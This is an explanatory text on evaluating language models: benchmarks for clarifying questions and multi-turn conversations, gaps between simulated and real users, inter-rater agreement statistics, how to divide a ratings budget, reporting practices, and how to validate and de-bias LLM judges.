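If the model in the example rises from 45% to 57% when it can ask, it recovers 12 of the 20 points, or 60%.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under all three conditions. Its 100 tasks were built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agents questioned a simulated client before writing any code, and they succeeded at a task only if the finished software passed every test.

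| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 67%, the highest of the nine models that could ask questions. All agents had instructions to clarify important details, so these results measure how well models ask questions when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted.

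An agent can obtain a fact and still misunderstand it. Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on what the client wanted, in a separate run from the coding so that the questions couldn't serve as hints. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that were hidden at first but that the client had later explained in full. A test that only counts the facts a model obtains would miss these errors.

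Ambig-SWE, an earlier test with 500 bug reports, shows how the benefit of asking can be overstated. When Claude Sonnet 4 could ask questions, it reached 89% of its score on full reports. That is a share of the whole score, which is usually higher than the share of the loss recovered. By the same measure, the model in the example would reach 88%, because it scored 57 with questions and 65 on complete prompts.

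The simulated user in Ambig-SWE knew everything in the full report and also which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of the bugs when it obtained this information and 37.9% when it didn't. To make the comparison fair, the simulated user should know only what the complete prompt contains.

Everyday requests are harder to score because no program can check the answer. For *InfoQuest*, de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) created 500 vague opening messages, each of which two different people might have sent. This gave 1,000 scenarios, two per message, and the same guess can't serve both people. After each reply, a judge model used a five-item checklist to assess how much the assistant had found out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, met an average of 4.39 items and needed about eight turns.

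The simulated user revealed at most one fact per message, so the number of turns partly reflects that limit. It also knew which items were outstanding and offered subtle guidance after two unproductive turns, so some of the model's success was due to the simulated user's help. The checklist measures information gathering, and a model could do that well and still give poor advice.

Math problems make a cleaner test because the evaluator can prove that something is missing. *A Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Request Missing Information* (Shen, 2025) removes one necessary condition from problems with known answers. In one problem, f(2) = 4 and f(x) = f(x − 2) + 3, so f(6) = 10. Without the second condition, f(6) could be any number, yet Shen reports that models tend to assume something and answer anyway.

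### When details arrive gradually

Users also add details without being asked. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One conversation opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages reveal how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. The simulated user supplied up to one piece per turn whether or not the model asked, so the test measures how well models use details that arrive after the first message.

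Fifteen models, tested on six kinds of task, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a 28% drop, but the detailed results match the 39% figure. In a control test, the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message and kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the drop. When the pieces came separately, the models tended to propose a full solution too early, based on their own assumptions, and then rely on it too heavily.

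Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found that models mostly became less consistent. The models' scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. An evaluator who runs each conversation once could easily get a misleading result. Restating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 93.0% when it received the complete instruction.

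Newer evidence suggests the problem persists. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that all five models it tested did worse when details arrived gradually, though the size of the drop depended on the model and the task. Ranking the models by their performance with complete instructions gave a different order from ranking them by how much performance they lost, so one ranking can't be used to predict the other.

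### Complete prompts as controls

Models rarely ask clarifying questions unless told to. VagueBench found that seven models asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of under-specified requests. Developers can raise that figure by encouraging a model to ask more, but the model may then question users whose prompts are already complete.

Suppose a model asks clarifying questions on 40 of 50 incomplete prompts and 30 of 50 complete ones. Its recall, the share of incomplete prompts on which it asks, is 80%. Its precision, the share of the prompts it asks about that are incomplete, is 40 out of 70, or 57%. An evaluator who tested only incomplete prompts would see the 80% recall but miss the needless questions.

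Precision also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 20% of real prompts need a clarifying question, the same model would ask one on 160 incomplete and 480 complete prompts out of every 1,000, for a precision of 25%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of complete prompts on which it asks, stays at 60% whatever the mix. An evaluator should report that rate along with recall.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured both rates with three instructions that encouraged clarifying questions to different degrees. The precision figures below assume equal numbers of shortened and full bug reports.

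| Model and instruction | Asked on shortened reports | Asked on full reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 82% | 3% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate encouragement | 91% | 24% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong encouragement | 94% | 93% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any instruction | 0% | 0% | None |

Llama has the highest recall in the table, but it responds with clarifying questions almost as often when nothing is missing. The wording of the instruction also affects how often models respond with questions. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so on only 19% of the shortened reports.

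*CLEAT* (2026) found the same problem among training methods, which could produce similar asking rates but substantially different accuracy in judging when to ask. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. VagueBench has two vague versions of every complete prompt, so a model that always asks would make the right decision 67% of the time. The benchmark also treats asking as the only correct first response to a vague prompt, even where answering with a stated assumption would save the user time.

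Even when a prompt is incomplete, some clarifying questions are unnecessary. *When and What to Ask* (2026) counts how often a model keeps asking after the user has supplied everything on the rubric. Other questions are relevant, but the user can't answer them. In Ambig-SWE, DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know.

### How simulated users distort results

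In most of these conversational tests, a language model plays the user and is given the hidden facts and rules for when to reveal them. In VagueBench, the simulated user reveals a fact only when a question matches it and otherwise deflects. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. These controls make a test easier to repeat, but few real users have someone correct their answers before they send them.

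A cooperative simulated user can make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. In the example, asking them raised the score by 12 points. If the simulated user always gave a useful reply but real users did so only 60% of the time, the gain would shrink to about 7 points.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulated users dealt with the same agent on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. *AutoSim* (2026) made a similar comparison for conversational search.

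| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Words per message | 12.8 | 37.5 | *AutoSim* |

The 77.8% comes from the most favourable simulated user, but most of the general-purpose models also produced higher success rates than people did. These simulated users tended to give names, order numbers and dates at the start, where a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. They also complained less when the agent went wrong. The people in this study played customers from written instructions, so people with real problems might differ even more from the simulated ones.

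Telling the model to act more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rate matched the human one less closely. *AutoSim* tried terse instructions and examples of real messages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated searchers from real ones. Changing the model's weights worked better.

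*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same benchmark's shopping tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

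Some evidence suggests that simulated users are hard to tell from real ones. For *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to pick the session with the real user from pairs of coding sessions. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging conversations individually can miss patterns across many of them. If a thousand simulated users all write long, polite messages, the sample is unrealistic even though each message looks normal on its own.

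### Checking the results with people

Real users can also react to clarifying questions in ways that a score for the final answer doesn't measure. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that participants made follow-up requests in 40% of trials with clarifying questions and 54% of those without. They also noticed fewer of the errors in the answers when there were clarifying questions, 40% compared with 50%. With 180 faulty answers in each condition, this second difference could be due to chance. Even so, fewer follow-ups don't prove that the answers are better, because people may be checking them less carefully.

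Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones. The evaluator should report whether the ranking of the models stays the same. The human sessions can also test the scoring. In their study, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had marked as failed.

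## Measuring agreement among human raters and choosing how many to use

Evaluators use human ratings to check automatic scores and simulated users, but people disagree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* examined two collections of comparisons between model answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rated each pair. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Some of that disagreement comes from faults in the evaluation and some from real differences among users. An evaluator needs to distinguish the two before retraining raters, rewriting the criteria or paying for more ratings.

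### Why raters disagree

| Cause | Example with the coffee question | What reduces it | What more raters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A rater misses a false claim about caffeine | Practice, shorter sessions, attention checks | Average the errors out, if raters err independently |
| Unclear instructions | Some raters mark down long answers and others don't | Clearer criteria, then training | Help little, since new raters get the same instructions |
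| Different imagined users | One rater pictures someone with hypertension | Telling raters who asked | Show which users raters imagine, not who really asks |
| Different values | One rater wants a recommendation, another only the facts | Nothing, and the evaluator shouldn't try | Measure the split more precisely |

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement from mistakes and unclear instructions noise, and disagreement from beliefs and experience signal. Disagreement that arises because raters imagine different users fits neither label well. The raters haven't made a mistake, but the evaluator can reduce the disagreement by telling them who asked. When raters disagree because their values differ, telling them which values to hold would only hide a real difference, so it makes more sense to report the split or let each rater mark every rating they consider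 reasonable.

*Diverging Preferences* also labels the causes of a sample of disagreements, allowing several causes for each. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, under-specified prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer to 14% and 24%. In one under-specified case, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the examples and agreed only moderately with each other about them.

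Written instructions can reduce disagreement quickly. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's answers before the team wrote guidelines and about 3% afterwards. The annotators also had more practice by then, which may explain part of the drop. Many of the disputes were about where a "partial answer" ended and a full answer or a failure began. A few worked examples near the boundary can settle such disputes.

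An evaluator can estimate how much disagreement is random error by having raters rate some of the same answers again a few days later. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. If raters contradict themselves on 25% of repeated answers and each other on 40%, random error alone would make two like-minded raters differ on about 25% of the answers. The other 15 points probably come from lasting differences in how raters read the instructions, who they imagine is asking, or what they value. Some raters will remember their first rating, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

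Asking raters for a one-line reason and a description of the user they pictured helps tell the lasting differences apart. Age, gender and nationality are weaker clues. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, and that demographic differences don't consistently explain disagreement on less social tasks, such as judging word similarity.

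### Percentage agreement needs a chance baseline

Percentage agreement has at least two meanings. One is the share of rater pairs that gave the same rating. The other, which Malaviya and colleagues use, is the share of raters who chose the majority option, averaged over all prompts. If two of three raters prefer answer A and one prefers B, the second measure gives 67%, while the first gives 33% because just one of the three pairs agrees.

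To find the chance baseline for the majority measure, suppose three raters toss coins to choose between two answers. All three match a quarter of the time, and otherwise they split two to one. With five raters, the possible splits are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2:

three raters: 1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 66.7% = 75%

five raters: 1/16 × 100% + 5/16 × 80% + 10/16 × 60% = 68.75%

When Malaviya and colleagues gave their five judge models no context, agreement among the judges was 64.0%, 68.0% and 73.2% for the three pairs of models compared. The first two figures are lower than would be expected if all five judges had chosen at random.

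The judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the score expected by chance. Five raters picking at random among three equally likely options would score 55.6%. But only 6–8% of the majority verdicts were ties. If each judge chose a tie 8% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin, the expected score would be about 64%. The judges' lowest score is no better than this chance level, and their highest is about nine points above it.

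The baseline also changed when the judges received context. Their ties almost disappeared, which by itself would raise the score of coin-tossing judges from about 64% to nearly 69%. This may account for part of the rise in agreement that Malaviya and colleagues attribute to context. Among people, ties mostly became more common, so the human figures may understate the gain.

Comparing people with judge models on this measure is also misleading, because the baseline is higher for three people than for five judges. The human raters scored between 66.0% and 71.3% without context, much like the judges, but these scores don't represent similar levels of agreement.

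### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa builds the baseline into the statistic. It applies to two raters who sort answers into categories, such as pass and fail:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but their ratings were otherwise unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers:

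| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 80%. Each passes 80% of the answers, so they would both pass an answer by chance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 68%:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The raters achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 100 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62.

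Kappa falls when most answers pass, even if the raters disagree no more often. In each row below, the raters disagree on 20 of 100 answers and have the same pass rate as each other.

| Both pass | Both fail | Pass rate | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0 | 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

If one rater passes all 100 answers and the other passes 95, observed and expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 for some subsets because one annotator chose the dominant category every time.

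The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one category dominates. For the rater who passes everything and the colleague who passes 95%, AC1 is about 0.95. The high AC1 and the kappa of zero are both correct, because the two raters usually agree but their ratings contain no evidence that they can recognise the same bad answers.

To learn whether raters can spot bad answers, an evaluator should look directly at the answers they failed. In the worked example, both raters failed only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them failed. The evaluator can also measure agreement on a separate sample with more bad answers, as long as the report gives that sample's pass rate next to its kappa.

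For the same reason, fixed thresholds for kappa are risky. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. By that rule, the pair of raters with a kappa of 0.375 would fail and the pair with 0.60 would be borderline, though both pairs disagree on 20 answers. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics, recommends interpreting these statistics in context, including the balance of categories and the number of raters.

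### Krippendorff's alpha

Most evaluations have more than two raters, and few people rate every answer. Krippendorff's alpha suits them better because it allows any number of raters and missing ratings. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

In the worked example, the raters disagree on 20% of the answers. Two ratings drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 32% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. This is almost the same as kappa, and skewed ratings lower both in the same way.

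Alpha can also take account of how far apart two ratings are. The version for numerical scales squares the difference, so on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Weighted kappa also gives larger disagreements more weight. It was only 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, two widely used datasets. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from that release would be too high.

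These statistics describe single ratings, but evaluators often average several. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that evaluators who do so should also report the reliability of the average, which is higher. If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

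The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several raters' scores. If a single rater's reliability is r = 0.4, the average has a reliability of 0.67 with three raters, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which they aren't if all the raters imagine the same user.

### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating on each of 1,000 prompts, ten on each of 100, or something in between. For an overall average, such as the share of answers that raters pass, more prompts are better. With N prompts and K ratings of each,

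variance of the average = (variance between prompts) ÷ N + (variance between ratings of the same prompt) ÷ (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the ratings among prompts. The first term shrinks only with more prompts. Suppose the variance is 0.15 between prompts and 0.10 between ratings of the same prompt. A thousand prompts with one rating each estimate the pass rate to within about 3 percentage points, while a hundred prompts with ten ratings each estimate it only to within about 8.

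*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. System rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach a different conclusion for some purposes. They wanted to know how many ratings it takes to show that one model matches human responses better than another, including the ways people disagree. They used a simulation because no real dataset has enough ratings to try every combination:

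1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, so that simulated people disagree about as much as the real ones did.
2. Draw N items and, for each, K human responses.
3. Draw K responses per item for model A from the same pattern as the people, which makes A an ideal model.
4. Do the same for model B, but mix in 10–40% random noise, so that B is certainly worse.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and check whether a significance test detects that A is better.

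The experiments covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. The data came from social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), texts rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets.

The best number of ratings per item depended mainly on the metric. Accuracy measures only whether the model's most common response matches the most common human one. Total variation compares the full spread of responses, so it distinguishes a 51–49 split from a 95–5 split. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference at 30% noise, along with the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result.

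| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

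Pandita and colleagues report that, on every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings, and that the smallest budgets almost always used more than ten ratings per item. A single rating can't show whether people disagree, so a metric that depends on how they disagree needs many ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for Google Research, say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. But they recommend adding items instead of raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

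The problem with copying these designs is that they use only one to about eight items, which is the budget in the last column divided by the ratings per item. So few can be enough in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models are better at some prompts than others, so eight questions are too few to compare two assistants. The results also favour fewer ratings per item when the aim is to estimate the size of the difference. The narrowest confidence intervals came with one to eight ratings per item for total variation and with one for accuracy. Pandita and colleagues note that they haven't tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

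An earlier simulation study by the same team, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026), suggests much larger numbers. It used numerical ratings from seven datasets and found that even five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in average error took at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. Part of the gap between 1,000 and 25,000 total ratings probably comes from how different the simulated models were, since both studies found that comparing more similar models takes more ratings.

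Homan and colleagues also found that the best way to split a fixed budget between items and ratings per item depends on the metric. For average error, it helped to collect more ratings per item, up to 100. Adding items helped more when the metric was the number of items each model wins. Small changes in two models' scores often leave the winner of an item unchanged, so extra ratings add little. A win rate from pairwise comparisons resembles this second metric.

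Both simulations treat every rating as independent, but in practice the same person rates many answers and brings the same habits to each. A thousand ratings from five people are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand from a hundred people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, accounts for this. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for those groups raised the smallest sufficient number of ratings from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight metrics, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for three others.

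A mixed design is a sensible compromise for a typical comparison of assistants. With 1,000 ratings, an evaluator could collect one rating on each of 500 prompts and ten on each of another 50. The 500 cover a wide range of requests, and the 50 show how much raters disagree and about what. The evaluator should average the ten ratings of each prompt before calculating the overall score, or those 50 prompts will count for half the result. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how many people an answer fails should use a larger share of the ratings for repeated ratings of the same prompts.

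### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can judge these choices only if evaluators report them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do. The team started with 9,172 papers from major computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that seemed to study long generated text and use human evaluation. The team sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, confirmed that 284 qualified, and coded those 284 by hand against 20 reporting criteria.

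| Information | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of answers rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 9% |

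The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items, and none reported all of them. Some items don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16. They gave credit for even minimal information, so the reporting is probably worse than the percentages suggest. The evaluations themselves may be better than the reporting, since some teams will have trained their raters without mentioning it.

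The papers most often used three raters, and the median sample was 170 answers. None used a power analysis to calculate how many ratings it would take to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that reported agreement, the median sample used to calculate it was 190. For ratings like those in the worked example, a sample of that size would be enough to estimate kappa to within about 0.18.

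The review reports its own agreement figures inconsistently. Its methods section gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions, but the passage it offers as an example for other researchers gives 73% and 0.54 for the same study. Both sets come from only five papers. The largest gaps in the table are too wide for these problems to matter much, but differences of a few points between criteria mean little.

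### Running a human evaluation

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should decide what the result will be used for, since that determines the metric and how to divide the budget. The rest can follow six steps:

1. **Recruit many raters and give each a modest share of the work.** Choose people who resemble the expected users, or who have the expertise to check the answers, and record which. Keep sessions short. In a small experiment by Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, comparing every pair of eight texts took people about an hour. Three of the five who did it found it tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming.
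2. **Write the instructions.** Define each criterion, give examples on both sides of the boundary, and say whether length and formatting count. Tell raters who asked, or tell them to judge for a general reader.
3. **Train raters on practice answers.** Mei and colleagues had their annotators code ten papers independently, discuss the differences with the lead researchers, and then code five new ones. Testing on new material matters because people can simply remember the agreed answers. Discussion should settle how to apply the criteria. If it also teaches raters the lead researcher's tastes, agreement will rise while validity falls.
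4. **Pilot the task in person with a few raters.** Popp and colleagues had given their 20 participants definitions and guidelines, but many still struggled to understand the task, and 45% had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest". Participants often used the written comment box only after a reminder, so an evaluator who relied on comments alone would have missed much of this confusion.
5. **Collect the main ratings independently.** Fix the instructions first, and discard pilot ratings made under earlier versions. Randomise the order of the answers, repeat a few to measure self-consistency, and keep every individual rating with an anonymous rater number. Majority votes can't be turned back into individual ratings later.
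6. **Report enough for someone else to repeat the study.** Give the instructions, the number of prompts, the number of raters and ratings per prompt, how the evaluator recruited, trained and paid them, and any ratings removed. State how the agreement figure treats ties, and put raw agreement, a chance-corrected statistic and the pass rate side by side. The main result needs a confidence interval that allows for the same people having rated many answers.

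## Validating language models as judges

Many evaluators collect human ratings for only a small set of answers, because rating every answer would cost too much. They use these ratings to check a judge model, which then rates the remaining answers. In the usual check, several people rate each answer in a validation set, and the evaluator treats the majority rating as correct. The judge's score is the share of these answers to which it gives the majority rating.

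This method assumes that each answer has one correct rating. Suppose a reply to "Is coffee good for you?" has to warn adequately about caffeine, and it includes one sentence on the subject. That is enough for a healthy reader but not for someone with hypertension, so "pass" and "fail" are both reasonable. A rating is indeterminate when more than one rating of the same answer is reasonable, and vague prompts produce many indeterminate ratings. If three of five people pass the reply, the method counts a judge that fails it as wrong, just as it would if all five had passed it.

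A high agreement percentage can also hide the difficult cases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. Leaving out pairs that people called a tie, the judges matched people on 79–85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but with that baseline, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The omitted ties probably account for much of the rest. If so, the judges did worst on pairs where people saw no clear winner.

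### What a forced choice hides

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which a rater has to pick exactly one option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. They separate three influences on the rating that a person finally gives:

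1. Interpretation: people differ in which ratings they would consider reasonable after careful thought.
2. Error: a rater misreads the answer or clicks the wrong button.
3. Forced choice: a rater who considers several ratings reasonable has to pick one of them.

With two options and no errors, the forced-choice result is

share choosing pass = share who accept only pass + share who accept both × chance that they then pick pass

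Suppose 40% of raters accept only "pass", 20% accept only "fail" and 40% accept both. If those who accept both choose at random, 60% of all raters will choose "pass". If they always choose "fail" to be safe, only 40% will choose "pass". A group in which 60% accept only "pass" and 40% accept only "fail" would also produce 60% "pass" ratings. An evaluator who has only the forced choices can't tell this group from one in which 40% accept both and choose at random.

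This matters for validation because a judge model may resolve borderline cases differently from people. In the example below, people and two judge models rate 100 answers to the coffee question for their caffeine warnings. When people must choose between pass and fail, they fail the borderline answers to be safe. The strict judge also fails them, while the lenient judge passes them.

| Number of answers | Reasonable ratings | People's forced choice | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
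|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Pass only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | Fail only | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 30 | Pass or fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The strict judge matches human ratings on all 100 answers and the lenient judge on only 70, so an evaluator using the usual check would choose the strict judge. But if the evaluator wants to know how often an answer is acceptable, meaning that "pass" is a reasonable rating, the correct figure is 80%. The lenient judge's estimate is also 80%, while the strict judge's is 50%.

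The strict judge would be better for an evaluator who wanted to pass only answers that nobody could reasonably fail. The evaluator therefore has to decide what "acceptable" means before validating a judge, including how many raters must consider a pass reasonable. It may be more informative to report both that 50% of the answers clearly pass and that another 30% could reasonably pass or fail.

### Choosing a judge with response sets

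To compare a judge with response sets, the evaluator first calculates how often people include each rating. Suppose 70% of people mark "pass" as reasonable for an answer and 60% mark "fail". These add up to more than 100% because some people mark both. The judge, run several times with the same instructions, includes "pass" 50% of the time and "fail" 60% of the time. Its squared error on that answer is

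(0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.04

The evaluator averages each judge's error over all answers and picks the judge with the lowest average. A judge scores well if it reproduces the split among people, whereas under the usual check it scores well only by matching the majority.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this approach with nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. They compared the judge selected using each agreement measure with the one that would have worked best in practice, either for filtering answers or for estimating how common a property was. Judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

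In a task on the fluency of summaries, a measure based on forced choices selected GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Selecting GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. Judges also varied widely in how they resolved borderline cases. In the same task, when a judge chose the negative rating, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

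The experiment's main weakness is that the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the response sets people might have given, using a range of assumptions. The 31% figure is also a worst case, and the judges are old models. The study shows that standard validation can pick a much worse judge, but it does not show how often that happens with real raters.

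Response sets take raters more effort, and some may mark both options because they are unsure rather than because they consider both reasonable. A separate "can't tell" option would help distinguish these cases. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings doesn't need to start again. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. When no new ratings were collected, comparing the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's usually worked better than comparing majorities.

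The easiest remedy is to make the ratings less indeterminate. The evaluator can tell both the human raters and the judge model who asked the question, or add a "borderline" option and define when to use it. Some indeterminacy will remain where people's values differ.

### Biases and their present size

Judge models can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. The easiest bias to measure is a preference based on answer order. The evaluator shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counts how often it picks the answer shown first. An unbiased judge does so half the time. In tests Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, the distance from half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. At 0.192, a judge picks the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models were generally less biased,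 but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083.

A judge can have a low average position bias and still give many unstable verdicts. If it always picks the answer shown first on 15% of pairs and always picks the one shown second on another 15%, its average bias is zero, yet swapping the answers changes the winner on 30% of pairs. The evaluator should therefore also report this flip rate. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 12.7% on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench.

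The remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments. Verdicts that change with the order count as ties, because the judge has shown no reliable preference.

Length bias seems to have become much smaller. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 models, though they caution that they used only one set of instructions. A correlation so close to zero is slightly surprising, since longer answers are sometimes more complete and even a fair judge might prefer them a little. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1 did little better than guessing on RubricBench, where many of the worse answers were longer or better formatted. Length and style may matter little on average but still mislead a judge when they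 favor the worse answer.

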